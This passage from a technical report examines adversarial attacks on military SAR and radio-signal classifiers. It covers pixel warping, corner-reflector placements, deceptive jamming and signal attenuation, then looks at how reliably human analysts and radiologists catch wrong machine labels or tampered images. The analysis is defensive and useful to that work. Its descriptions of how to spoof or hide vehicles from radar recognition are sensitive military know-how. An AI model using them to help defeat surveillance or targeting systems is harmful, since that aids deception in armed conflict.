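An analyst with the complex data can make two further checks that are impossible with only the magnitude image, because they need the phase. Software can split the 230-metre flight path into two halves and build a coarser image from each, which shows whether a bright point was visible along the whole path or only flashed for part of it. It can also compare the phases from two flights along the same path to detect ground movement of a few millimetres, or soil disturbed by a vehicle.

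Complex data also let software describe a vehicle by its scattering centres. At the high frequencies that SAR uses, the echo of a complicated object is close to the sum of the echoes from a small number of points on it. One widely used model gives the echo at frequency f and viewing angle φ as a sum of terms of the form

A · (jf/f_c)^α · exp(−j4πf(x cos φ + y sin φ)/c)

multiplied by two further factors that describe how the echo changes with angle. Here A is the strength of one scattering centre, x and y give its position, f_c is the radar's centre frequency, and j is the square root of −1. The exponential is the phase that comes from the distance to the point. The exponent α depends on the shape: it is 1 for a three-sided corner, ½ for a cylinder and 0 for a sphere.

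In principle, software can tell a corner from a sphere. In the simulated radar's sweep, f/f_c runs from about 0.97 to 1.03, so the magnitude of a corner's echo grows by about 6% from one end to the other while a sphere's stays the same. That is a small difference to measure against speckle, and the magnitude image doesn't show it because both shapes appear as a white dot.

### Attacks that alter pixels

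Almost all the research on fooling SAR classifiers uses the MSTAR dataset, which the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory collected in the 1990s. It contains radar images of ten kinds of vehicle, taken from every side. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* reports that accuracy on these images rose from 84.66% for an early network in 2014 to over 99% two years later.

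Part of that success may come from the background rather than the vehicles. Lemeire and colleagues note that all the MSTAR images of a given class show the same physical scene from different angles. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise the ground where the T-72 stood.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this explanation. They computed small pixel changes against one network, confined them to the vehicle, its shadow or the background, and tried the altered chips on seven other networks. Changes to the background fooled those networks 33.32% of the time on average, against 8.64% for the shadow and 4.88% for the vehicle. Kim and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because a change to the vehicle suits the network they computed it against too closely. But the background also takes up most of the chip, so a fixed limit per pixel allows a larger total change there, and the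 experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, the most effective changes against unfamiliar networks were in the background, which a reviewer would hardly look at.

Geometric warping exploits the same weakness. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) move the brightness values around without changing them. They divide the chip into nine squares and place a control point at the centre of each. A program shifts the points slightly, stretching the image smoothly between them, and keeps adjusting the shifts to raise the classifier's error. The middle point, which sits on the vehicle, has a tight limit, while the eight points around it may move farther.

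When the attacker had full knowledge of the networks, the warp succeeded against 78.62% of the chips that the eight networks had originally labelled correctly, compared with 74.11% for the best of eight rival attacks. Common defences did little to stop it. On one network, JPEG compression reduced the success rate only from 81.73% to 78.60%, and training the network on altered images reduced it to 62.95%.

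A reviewer who knows how to identify vehicles in radar images can probably still do so after an attack of this kind, because a slightly stretched field doesn't make a tank look like a truck. The attacker also needs access to the digital image. Zhang and colleagues concede that producing the warp physically "remains challenging".

### Attacks that add reflectors

An adversary will find it hard to break into the radar system and edit its images, as *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* points out, so researchers began looking for image changes that a real object could cause.

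In 2022, *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* used the scattering-centre model to add a few extra scattering centres to an image instead of changing arbitrary pixels. A program searched for the strength, position and shape that would most raise the classifier's error, and the model turned these into pixels. One added scattering centre fooled eight networks 53.7% of the time on average, two 77.1% and three 87.2%. The changes were also more robust to noise and filtering than ordinary pixel attacks. In one example, a network labelled a rocket launcher as a tank with 97.43% confidence.

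Later researchers doubted that anyone could build these scatterers. The search could place them in the vehicle's shadow, and Lemeire and colleagues object that no radar pulse reaches that area to be reflected. In *SAR-AE-SFP*, Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) use the term "pseudo physics" for attacks that consider how objects scatter radar waves but leave out the imaging process. The 2022 paper has held up better as a study of defence. Training a classifier on the added scatterers improved its accuracy under attack by more than 40% on average, while training on pixel attacks hardly helped.

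SAIPAS, the attack by Lemeire and colleagues, starts with metal corner reflectors. Each returns a strong echo over about a quarter of the compass, so four facing outwards at right angles cover every direction from which an aircraft might take a radar image. That leaves 13 numbers to choose: the two coordinates and the tilt of each reflector, and the direction in which the first one faces. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many trial arrangements and recombines them, searches for values that raise the classifier's error over views about 10° apart. The program simulates the reflectors' echoes, forms an image from them and adds it to a real MSTAR image.

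The 69.1% fooling rate for four reflectors is against one classifier, AConvNet, which the attacker knew. Random arrangements with the same all-round coverage fooled it only 7.4% of the time, so adding a few bright dots is usually not enough. The rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight. If the attacker knew the exact viewing angle, one reflector fooled the classifier 99.2% of the time, but the researchers measured that figure on the same images they had used to place the reflector. The attack partly carried over to classifiers that the attacker hadn't studied. For example, arrangements computed against AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time.

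The simulation makes several assumptions that favour the attacker. It leaves out echoes that bounce between the hull and a reflector, and it includes echoes from reflectors that the hull would block. The brightness of the reflectors is also partly a guess, because MSTAR images have no absolute scale. Lemeire and colleagues set the peak brightness of a reflector seen head-on to half the average brightness of the vehicles' brightest pixels. In the field, a crew would have to mount each reflector precisely, possibly across a hatch or a sight, and realign the reflectors if the vehicle moved relative to them.

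No one appears to have published a flight test of such an attack yet. The revised text of SAIPAS, which cites a video accessed on 6 October 2026, reports none. Armed forces may have run unpublished trials.

### One bright point from the reviewer's side

Suppose a reviewer sees a bright point at the edge of what may be a tank. It could come from a corner reflector with triangular plates, which meet at right angles like the inside corner of a box. A pulse that enters the corner bounces off all three plates and goes back the way it came. Engineers describe the strength of such an echo by its radar cross-section. A large metal sphere that returned the same power would have a silhouette of that area. For triangular plates with inner edges of length a, facing the radar, the cross-section is

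4πa⁴ ÷ 3λ²

For edges of 0.30 metres and a wavelength of 0.03 metres, the formula gives 4π × 0.0081 ÷ 0.0027, or about 38 square metres. A sphere with the same radar cross-section would be nearly 7 metres across, while the reflector would fit in a rucksack. Square plates with the same edge length, as in the SAIPAS simulation, return nine times as much.

Ordinary parts of a tank can produce the same echo. By the standard formulas, a flat plate about 23 centimetres square has a radar cross-section of 38 square metres if it faces the radar exactly. A step where two plates 19 centimetres square meet at a right angle has the same cross-section. A hull has many such plates and steps, so the reviewer could not identify the source of the echo even from a perfect measurement of its brightness.

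The display also hides differences in strength between bright objects. Suppose grass has a radar cross-section of 0.03 square metres for each square metre of ground, a plausible round figure. A pixel 30 centimetres square then has a cross-section of about 0.0027 square metres, and the reflector's magnitude is about 118 times that of the grass. Under the recipe from Doerry's report, everything above nine times the median magnitude comes out white. If the median pixel is grass, any object with a cross-section above roughly 0.2 square metres looks as white as the reflector. A trained analyst might judge the strength of a very strong point from the faint streaks running through it, called sidelobes, but the streaks don't show what the point belongs to.

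Layover makes it hard for the reviewer to tell from the point's position whether it lies on the tank or beside it. If the beam is at 45° to the vertical, a metal fitting 2 metres up on the turret appears 2 metres nearer to the radar than it is. A reflector on the ground at that apparent position would fall on the same pixel.

A second image from another angle would help distinguish the flat plate from the reflector, because the plate fades after a few degrees while the reflector stays bright over a much wider range of angles. With only one image, it is sensible to give the point little weight and judge the vehicle by its size, shadow and other bright points. The analyst needs to know what those should look like.

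### Whether the change has to be subtle

Researchers disagree about how subtle an attacker's changes to a SAR image need to be. Lemeire and colleagues argue that the changes can be less subtle because people read SAR images poorly. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the warp, argue that a SAR image contains so little information that a change has to be fairly large to fool a classifier, which makes it easier to see.

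Both claims can be true. Someone who can flip between the original and altered image chips will easily see an added white dot, but a reviewer who has only the altered chip sees that dot among a dozen others and has no reason to suspect it.

Neither side tested its claim on people. Zhang and colleagues used formulas to compare altered chips with the originals. On one measure, structural similarity, identical images score 1, and the warp scored 0.57, the highest of the nine attacks. That low score probably overstates the difference a person would notice, since shifting a speckled field by a fraction of a pixel changes nearly all its values but leaves it looking the same. As with altered sound clips, the reviewer also has no original for comparison.

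Lemeire and colleagues have the better argument when a reviewer has only a single image. This is a problem for the defender, because a reviewer who reads SAR too poorly to notice an odd reflector will also struggle to reject a wrong label. The attacker may still have to hide from other observers. Lemeire and colleagues list reduced physical stealth as a drawback of using more reflectors, and someone using a drone with an ordinary camera might well notice eight metal corner reflectors on and around a tank.

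### False scenes from a jammer

A transmitter on the ground can make a false object appear in a radar image. Radar engineers call this form of spoofing deceptive jamming. The transmitter records each radar pulse, waits, adjusts the phase and sends the copy back. To place a false point 150 metres farther from the radar than itself, it waits one millionth of a second, the time radio waves take to travel the extra 150 metres and back.

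Because the aircraft is moving, the device must adjust the delay and phase for each of the 5,600 pulses. It calculates these from how much farther the false point would be from the aircraft than the device is. If the sequence is wrong, the point blurs or moves. The device therefore needs fairly accurate data on the aircraft's path, though errors matter less for false points close to the device, because the two distances change almost together. A false tank is a set of such points, and a false village may need many thousands. The delay and phase for every point must be recalculated before the next pulse.

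Supplying enough power is the easier part of spoofing an image. An ordinary echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way to the ground and again on the way back. A false signal makes only the return trip, so its strength falls with the square of distance, and a modest transmitter can appear brighter in the image than a real vehicle.

The shadow is often a reviewer's best clue. The false signal adds energy to the image but doesn't stop the real grass behind the false tank from reflecting pulses, so the area that should be in shadow stays grey. An opponent can avoid this by sending a complete false field, shadows included, that is strong enough to mask the real one. The real ground still shows faintly in the false shadows, but a reviewer would need to look closely and adjust the contrast to notice it.

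Hiding an object is harder for an opponent, because a transmitter has to remove energy by adding a signal. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) proposes a similar attack for ships. Patches pasted over part of a SAR image are conspicuous, so the attack instead subtracts a computed pattern from the ship's pixels, which dims the ship slightly. On 100 test images, the share of ships that the detector missed rose from 4% to 41.3%, and false alarms rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image.

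The experiment edited finished images, although its design resembles jamming. A real transmitter would have to send a signal that arrives opposite in phase to the ship's echo. To halve the echo with a signal of equal strength, the timing must be accurate to within about a twelfth of a cycle, or 2.4 millimetres of travel at a wavelength of 3 centimetres. That seems very difficult on a ship rolling at sea.

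If a system cuts out a SAR chip only where the detector reports a target, even a reviewer who reads radar well won't see the missed ships, because the system produces no chips for them. Someone would have to search the full image to find them, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

### Tests for an altered image

If the opponent has edited the image file, a forensic test may reveal traces that a viewer would miss. Edited SAR images can contain useful traces because speckle is very hard to fake.

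Speckle, the grain in a radar image, forms a different pattern in each part of a field. If software finds two patches with the same speckle, somebody has almost certainly copied one over the other, perhaps to cover a vehicle with grass. On uniform ground in an unsmoothed image, the standard deviation of the pixel power equals its average, so the ratio between them is 1. Averaging N independent images divides that ratio by √N, so a patch with a ratio of 0.5 matches an average of four images. If the field around it has a ratio of 1, the patch may come from another image. This ratio test works less well on towns and woods, where the ground itself varies, and it requires the stored pixel values because the display compresses them.

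Warping may also leave a trace, because moving pixels by fractions of a pixel requires the software to blend neighbouring ones, which smooths the speckle more in some places than in others. Zhang and colleagues tried several defences against their warp but no forensic test, so it is unclear how easily such a test would detect it. An attacker who knew about the test could add the lost speckle back.

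A person can check shadows without special software. All the shadows in a scene should point away from the radar, and on level ground each shadow's length should fit the object's height. A vehicle pasted in from an image taken from the opposite side will have its shadow on the wrong side. To avoid this, a careful forger would choose a source image taken from the right angle, and the MSTAR dataset alone has hundreds of views of each vehicle.

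The most reliable test is to form the image again from the radar's original samples. If an armed force keeps those samples where the opponent cannot reach them, software can rebuild the image and subtract it from the one on the screen, revealing any edit to the finished image, however subtle. The test will not reveal a jammer's false tank, because the receiver recorded that signal along with everything else and the rebuilt image will contain it too. It will also miss a metal reflector beside a real tank, because the reflector returns a genuine echo with the right phase and sidelobes.

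## Experiments on people checking radar images

A trained analyst can use several clues to identify a vehicle in a radar image. To measure how often analysts identify vehicles correctly, researchers show people images whose contents are already known and count the mistakes. They also have to separate two causes of error. Some people can't tell a tank from a truck, while others can but are too ready or too reluctant to say "tank".

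### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Suppose a reviewer looks at 100 SAR chips, 10 of tanks and 90 of trucks, and says "tank" or "not a tank" each time. The hit rate is the share of tanks they call tanks. The false-alarm rate is the share of trucks they call tanks. Neither rate means much without the other, since someone who says "tank" every time has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target, which varies from image to image but is higher on average when a target is there. The observer says "target" whenever the evidence passes a certain level, called the criterion. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for targets and non-targets, then

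d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it is 0 for someone who is guessing. The criterion, c, is positive for a cautious observer and negative for one who says "target" readily.

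Two reviewers can be equally good at telling tanks from trucks but differ in how much evidence they need before calling something a tank. A reviewer with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 50% has a d′ of 1.64 and a criterion of −0.82. Another, with rates of 50% and 5%, has the same d′ but a criterion of +0.82. Among the 100 chips, the first would find nine or ten of the tanks and mistake 45 trucks for tanks, while the second would find five tanks and mistake four or five trucks for tanks.

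A machine's label could lower d′, which would make people worse at telling targets from other objects. It could also move only the criterion, in which case people would tell them apart as well as before but need less evidence to agree with the machine.

### Reading the images without help

*Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition* (Matzen, Haass and colleagues, 2015) compared three groups of eight people. The first group were professional SAR analysts. The second, mostly radar engineers, worked with SAR images regularly but not as analysts. The third were Sandia National Laboratories employees who had never worked with SAR.

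Everyone saw 20 pairs of images. Each pair had an ordinary SAR picture of a place and an image showing where the ground had changed between two radar passes. Half the pairs contained a target, a kind of change that the analysts look for in their daily work. People had up to 45 seconds to say whether a target was present and how sure they were.

The novices were right 56.9% of the time, the engineers' group 70.0% and the analysts 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each group gave 160 answers, so the analysts beat the engineers' group by only seven correct answers, which was not a statistically significant difference. The difference in speed was significant, with analysts taking 9.5 seconds on average, the engineers' group 14.5 and novices 22.4.

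These are percentages of correct answers, so they don't separate sensitivity from criterion. If each group had made as many misses as false alarms, sensitivity (d′) would have been about 1.3 for the analysts, 1.05 for the engineers' group and 0.35 for the novices.

The novices did little better than chance, which weakens the premise that a reviewer can read the evidence without the machine. They had almost no independent reading to compare with a label. The analysts did have one, but they were wrong about a quarter of the time on familiar work, with no opponent involved. The researchers chose the 20 pairs, so a normal day's images could be easier or harder.

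*Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, by Matzen, Haass and colleagues, is a later analysis of where people looked in the same experiment. A program used features such as contrast to estimate how eye-catching each part of an image was. These estimates accounted for 71% of the variation between images in how much novices looked at the area around the target, compared with 52% for the engineers' group and 2% for the analysts. An opponent could therefore probably draw an untrained reviewer's attention away from a vehicle by putting something bright elsewhere in the scene, but this would be less likely to work on an analyst. That is an inference from ten images, none of which contained a deliberate distraction.

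Ewing, Redding and Kettler (2007), in *Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational context*, tested image analysts under conditions as close as possible to real surveillance work. The target's contrast with its surroundings and the amount of background clutter accounted for most of the variation in how often the analysts detected it. An opponent can influence both by parking among trees, without knowing anything about the classifier. Contrast also depends on how the image is displayed, since a display curve that turns every strong echo white removes the contrast between a vehicle and a bright tree.

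### Cues from a real detector

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), examines what happens when a machine points at the target or at something else. The experiment used radar images that a US Air Force F-15 had collected over Florida two years earlier. Every image contained three vehicles: a Scud missile launcher, a large truck that resembled it, and a smaller van. Observers had to click on the launcher and then rate their confidence from 1 to 6. The launcher was about 11 pixels long and the truck about seven, and length was the best way to tell them apart.

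The 12 observers had no operational experience with radar, although nine had taken part in earlier studies with SAR images. Each did 180 trials with four white boxes marking places that a detection program had picked, and 180 trials with the same images and no boxes. They could switch the boxes off, and they could click outside them. In a third of the images with boxes, none of the four boxes marked a vehicle.

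Overall, accuracy was 79% both with and without the boxes, but average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 with them. See and colleagues regard the extra confidence as a benefit, since operators need to keep making decisions in difficult conditions. It looks more like a drawback for someone whose job is to catch the machine's errors, because people who feel surer without being right more often have less reason to look again.

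The results vary a good deal with what the boxes marked and with the terrain. The images showed an open field, a road beside a line of trees, and an area of bushes and scattered pines, which had the most clutter.

| What the boxes marked | Open field | Treeline | Scattered pines | All sites | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 4.1 |
| No vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% | 3.9 |
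| Launcher and truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% | 4.7 |
| All three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% | 4.7 |

See and colleagues concluded that people do worse when every cue is false than when they have no cues. That is the most obvious interpretation of the drop from 80% to 61% at the treeline. Correct answers also took longer with false cues, averaging 8.3 seconds compared with 5.5. The drop in d′, from 1.8 to 1.6, was not statistically significant.

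At the open field, all 12 observers found the launcher 100% of the time when all four boxes were wrong. It is hard to see how wrong boxes could have helped them. More likely, the images differed. The boxes came from a real program, so the images on which it missed every vehicle were a separate set, and those from the open field may have been easy for people. Likewise, the treeline images on which the program failed may also have been hard for people. The "no boxes" row doesn't show whether this is so, because it averages over all the images at each site, including those on which the program did well.

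Average accuracy across all the images at each site gives another reason for doubt. It was 94%, 83% and 62% with boxes, and 95%, 80% and 63% without them. If false cues did serious harm, good cues must have made up for it almost exactly at all three sites. Alternatively, the boxes may have hardly affected accuracy, and the rows may differ because the images do. See and colleagues showed every image with and without boxes, so they could have compared each set with its own unaided trials, but the report doesn't give that comparison.

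The confidence ratings are more worrying. Among the scattered pines, people chose correctly 63% of the time without boxes and rated their confidence at 3.1. With boxes on the launcher and the truck, they chose correctly only 53% of the time but rated their confidence at 4.3. The same caution about the images applies. Still, a box on the truck correctly marks a vehicle but may make observers more confident in mistaking it for the launcher. A reviewer would be in much the same position if a classifier mistook one vehicle for another.

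Two older experiments that See and colleagues review suggest that software cues help people less when there are more false ones. In a 1986 simulation of radar missions, people designated the right target with a probability of 0.67 without cues, 0.93 with cues and no false alarms, 0.90 with one false alarm per image, and 0.67 with three. In a 1980 study, the software always marked the true target along with one, four or eight false ones, and performance improved significantly only when there was one false alarm. The participants said that more than four false alarms distracted them, but that too few made them uneasy.

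Every image in the 1997 task contained a launcher, so nobody had to decide that there was no target, as someone checking labels in the field might have to. The original scenes also contained corner reflectors like those in the SAIPAS attack, but the researchers painted over them with background pixels, so the experiment can't show how people respond to reflectors.

### Telling analysts how reliable the machine is

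Setter, Marciano and colleagues at the University of Haifa (2007) tested 12 expert SAR analysts from the Israeli Air Force for their conference paper *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects from the MSTAR dataset, and the analysts marked those they thought were targets.

In half the blocks, red rectangles surrounded some of the objects, as if a recogniser had picked them out. Before each of these blocks, the researchers accurately told the analysts what share of the rectangles were on true targets (80%, 50% or 33%). For comparison, the analysts also worked through mirror images of the same scenes without rectangles. Unlike the 1997 report, the paper gives the results for each block with rectangles alongside those for the matching block without them. The last column below gives the criterion, calculated for this report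 from the average rates.

| Stated reliability | Hit rate with cues (without) | False-alarm rate with cues (without) | Criterion with cues (without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% (58%) | 27% (18%) | 0.03 (0.37) |
| 50% | 69% (69%) | 23% (24%) | 0.12 (0.11) |
| 33% | 52% (66%) | 21% (26%) | 0.38 (0.12) |

When the analysts knew the recogniser was good, they found 13 percentage points more of the targets but also made more false alarms. When they knew it was poor, they found about 14 points fewer and made fewer false alarms. Hardly anything changed when it was 50% reliable. The effect on false alarms was weaker than the effect on hits and just missed the usual threshold for significance. Setter and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the change in d′ and concluded that the cues had shifted the analysts' criterion.

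A misprint makes the d′ figures hard to use. The table prints the differences in d′ with the opposite sign from those in its other columns. Cues slightly raised d′ at 80% and at 33% if the signs are wrong, but slightly lowered it if the researchers swapped the two column headings. With 12 analysts and 12 images in a block, the study could also have missed a modest change in either direction, so it doesn't show that cues have no effect on sensitivity.

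The evidence for the shift in hits is stronger. At 33%, two out of three rectangles were wrong, and the analysts became cautious in general and missed targets they would otherwise have found. An opponent who only wanted to hide tanks could therefore benefit from making the recogniser look unreliable.

### Wrong cues that people accept, and vehicles they never look at

Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2008), in *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids*, tested 25 analysts on 72 images. The targets were a tank and two kinds of armoured vehicle, and the distractors were a truck and a bulldozer. A simulated recogniser put a red ellipse around 80% of the targets, and 80% of its ellipses were on targets. The researchers left five analysts out of the results because they did so badly, so the averages for the other 20 overstate how well the whole group did.

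The study compared two kinds of magnifier and tested whether reference pictures of the vehicles helped. Neither the type of magnifier nor the pictures affected accuracy. In every condition, the analysts found 78% to 80% of the targets and marked 26% or 27% of the distractors.

These rates were close to the recogniser's own, so the researchers checked whether the analysts were copying it. The analysts marked 84% of the targets that had an ellipse and about 40% of the distractors that had one. Setter and colleagues take this as evidence that the analysts were interpreting the images for themselves, and they were, since someone copying the recogniser would have marked every target and distractor that had an ellipse. But the analysts still accepted about four in ten of the wrong labels that a reviewer is meant to reject, even though they had only five kinds of vehicle to choose from and no time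 limit.

The overall hit rate implies that the analysts marked only about 60% of the targets without an ellipse. They were therefore more likely to mark a target if it had an ellipse, which fits the shift in criterion in the 2007 experiment. For just the vehicles with ellipses, the hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 1.25 and a criterion of about −0.37.

If an analyst asked for help with a truck that the recogniser had wrongly marked, the window of reference pictures first showed one of the three target vehicles, chosen at random. The analyst could then scroll to the truck. This might have misled people further, but false alarms were no more common with the window than without it, and most analysts had little use for it.

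Nine of the analysts did a shorter version of the task while a camera tracked their eye movements. They spent an average of about 3.4 seconds looking at each vehicle with an ellipse and 2.4 seconds at each of the others. They never looked at 52 vehicles, about 6% of those shown, and vehicles with an ellipse were no less likely to be missed. They also sometimes went back to vehicles they had already examined and left unmarked. Some analysts scanned in an orderly way and others more or less at random, and they seem to have lost track of where they had looked.

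Analysts can miss something on a display because they never look at it. Setter and colleagues suggest a simple remedy, which is to let analysts mark the vehicles they have rejected in a different colour. Showing SAR chips one at a time would also prevent this failure, but the reviewer would no longer see the surroundings.

### When the stated reliability is wrong

Agreeing more readily with a machine that is usually right is good policy. Let p be the probability that a label is correct. Signal detection theory says that a reviewer should accept the label whenever the evidence is at least

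(1 − p)/p × (cost of accepting a wrong label ÷ cost of rejecting a right one)

times as likely to come from a target as from something else. If both mistakes cost the same and p is 80%, this comes to ¼, so the reviewer should accept the label even if the image points mildly the other way. If p is one-third, it comes to 2, and the image has to support the label clearly.

A reviewer who follows this rule with a d′ of 1.25, like the Haifa analysts on vehicles with an ellipse, will accept 96% of the correct labels and 69% of the wrong ones if they believe the machine is right 80% of the time. If they believe it is right one time in three, they will accept 53% of the correct labels and 12% of the wrong ones.

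An opponent can manipulate the input so that only a third of the labels are correct while the reviewer still believes that 80% are. Of every 100 labels, 67 would then be wrong, and the reviewer would accept 46 of those. A reviewer who knew the true figure would accept eight. The Haifa analysts were warier than the rule recommends, and at their measured rate of accepting 40% of wrong labels, they would accept about 27. None of the experiments described here tested this calculation, which also assumes that the manipulation doesn't affect how well the reviewer reads the image.

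A better recogniser makes the problem worse. The 1997 detector was crude and the Haifa ones were simulations, whereas recent networks label more than 99% of MSTAR images correctly. With p at 99% and both kinds of error counted as equally bad, this reviewer should, under the rule, accept practically every label, right or wrong, so the human check adds almost nothing. An armed force can change that by weighting the errors differently. If it counts a wrong strike as 100 times worse than a missed target, the reviewer should use an almost neutral criterion. But they would then accept about 27% of the wrong labels and reject about 27% of the right ones, which commanders might not tolerate for long.

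Setter and colleagues recommend giving analysts a valid estimate of the system's reliability, and they consider a confidence figure for each object promising. This is sensible when the system's errors are accidental, because its confidence will usually be higher when it is right. But an attack on the classifier can make it wrong with high confidence. In the added-scatterer attack, the network classified a rocket launcher as a tank with almost total confidence, and an analyst who had learned to check high-confidence results less carefully would have checked this one less carefully too.

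### Tampered CT scans

None of these radar experiments included an image altered to deceive the person or the machine. The Haifa researchers did paste vehicles into background scenes and match the directions of the shadows, but they weren't trying to fool anyone about what the vehicles were. The questionnaire afterwards covered only the viewing aids, so there is no way to tell whether any of the analysts noticed that the images were composites.

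The nearest comparison comes from medicine. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues altered three-dimensional lung CT scans, which a computer builds from X-ray measurements. Their program cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks the middle. A neural network then fills the gap with either a cancerous-looking nodule or healthy tissue that fits the anatomy around it. Resizing the cube blurs it, so the program adds noise to match the rest of the scan before pasting the cube back.

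The researchers also tested whether an attacker could access the scans. With a hospital's permission, they took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between the CT scanner and the hospital's network, and found that the scans travelled unencrypted. An attack at this point targets the digital record before it reaches the screen or any diagnostic software.

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then examined 80 complete scans. Mirsky and colleagues had added nodules to 30 of these and removed them from another 30, and didn't mention tampering. Each radiologist's verdict on each scan counts as one reading. On the 20 genuine scans, the radiologists found the cancer in 29 of 30 readings of diseased lungs and raised no false alarms on healthy ones. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added nodules. Where the program had removed the cancer, they missed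 it in 81 of 90 readings. Only one of them mentioned anything odd, which was some noise near one of the removals.

The researchers then told them about the attack and asked them to find the fakes in 20 more scans. They identified added nodules with 61% accuracy and removals with 39%. They also called a fair number of genuine findings fake and had little confidence in their answers. The warning helped somewhat. Added nodules fooled them 70% of the time, down from 99.2% in the first trial, although that earlier average also includes the results of a cancer-screening program. Removals still worked 90% of the time.

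Cruder forgeries were much easier to spot. One of the radiologists checked ten genuine scans mixed with ten into which a program had pasted a real nodule from another patient. The radiologist caught all ten fakes, which had cut airways, mismatched noise and edges that didn't line up, but also called three of the genuine scans fake. This result comes from one person, who knew that some of the scans were fake.

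Most of the assumptions behind human review held here. The radiologists had no machine label to sway them, could read the images very well, and spent about ten minutes on each scan. Review failed because the change that fooled the software also fooled them. Good forgeries fooled them even when they were looking for tampering.

A tumour added to a scan gives the person and the machine the same false picture, so its closest radar equivalents are a vehicle pasted into the image file, a false scene from a jammer or a good dummy tank. Added tumours are a poor guide to slight pixel changes that mislead only a classifier, or to a metal reflector beside a real tank, because there the picture still contains evidence of what the vehicle is. A forger working on radar images also has to get the speckle, shadow and viewing angle right, and nobody has tested whether a network could do this well enough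 to fool a SAR analyst.

Other differences suggest that a radar reviewer would do worse. The radiologists were almost perfectly accurate on genuine scans, whereas the SAR analysts at Sandia were right about three-quarters of the time. In the first CT trial, three-quarters of the scans were fake, while a reviewer in service might go months without seeing a fake and would reasonably want strong evidence before reporting one. Time could also matter. The Haifa analysts spent only about four seconds on each vehicle, even though they had no time limit.

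## Radio signals and spectrograms

People usually check a machine's label for a radio signal by looking at a spectrogram, which operators call a waterfall when it scrolls. It shows that something was transmitting, how wide a band it used and for how long. An armed force may also want to know the type of transmission or which individual radio sent it, but those answers often depend on details the spectrogram leaves out.

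### From samples to a waterfall

A receiver records a signal as I/Q samples, where I stands for "in phase" and Q for "quadrature". The receiver compares the incoming wave with a steady wave of its own to get I, and with a copy of that steady wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle to get Q. Each pair of numbers forms an arrow, as in a complex SAR pixel, and the arrow's direction is the phase. If a transmitter sends a plain wave at exactly the receiver's frequency, the arrow stays still, but if its frequency is slightly higher, the arrow turns steadily.

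Software makes the spectrogram with a short-time Fourier transform. Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, write it as

S(n, f) = Σ s[m] · w[m − n] · exp(−j2πfm/M)

where s[m] is sample number m, f is the number of a frequency bin and M is the number of bins. The window w fades to nothing on either side of time n, so the sum covers only a short stretch of the recording, called a frame. The exponential turns each arrow backwards at the rate that belongs to bin f. If the signal contains that frequency, the turned arrows line up and add to a large total. Otherwise they point in all directions and mostly cancel. The software repeats this for every bin, moves on to the next frame, and plots the magnitude of each result. The phase of S doesn't appear on the screen.

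The length of the frame limits how finely the plot can separate frequencies. Suppose a receiver takes 20 million samples a second and the software transforms 1,024 at a time. Each frame lasts 1,024 ÷ 20,000,000 seconds, or 51.2 microseconds, and each frequency bin is 20,000,000 ÷ 1,024 hertz wide, or 19.5 kHz. Suppose also that one of two otherwise identical radios transmits 200 Hz too high because of a small flaw in its oscillator. That offset would help to identify the radio, but it is only about a hundredth of a bin, so both radios appear in the same column of the waterfall.

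The I/Q samples still contain the offset. A 200 Hz offset turns the arrow 3.7° in one frame and 72° in a millisecond, and software can measure this rotation if the signal is strong enough. The software would need frames of 100,000 samples to give the offset its own bin. Each frame would last 5 milliseconds, and the plot would combine everything that happened in that time.

More detail is lost when the data is displayed on a screen. This receiver produces about 19,500 frames a second, so a waterfall that shows ten seconds on 1,000 rows must combine about 195 frames in each row. If the software averages them, a burst that fills a single frame looks 23 decibels weaker than it was.

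### What the two kinds of classifier look for

Modulation recognition identifies how a transmitter puts data onto its wave. In BPSK, the arrow representing the wave points in one of two opposite directions, and each direction stands for one bit. QPSK uses four directions and 8PSK eight, while 16QAM uses 16 combinations of direction and length. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machine learning for radio, lists jamming, eavesdropping, locating transmitters and decoding an adversary's messages among the military uses of such sensing. Recognisers also work on live signals. In *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Architecture for Over-the-Air Automatic Modulation Classification Using SDR*, Padhya, Acharya and colleagues (2025) report 93.48% accuracy for a recogniser they tested on broadcasts from an FM transmitter they had built.

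A waterfall plot is a poor way to check modulation labels. If a BPSK signal and a QPSK signal send symbols at the same rate with the same pulse shape, their average spectra are identical, because the spectrum doesn't depend on which phases the symbols use. A reviewer might be able to tell an analog voice broadcast from a data link, but couldn't tell from the plot whether the link used BPSK or QPSK.

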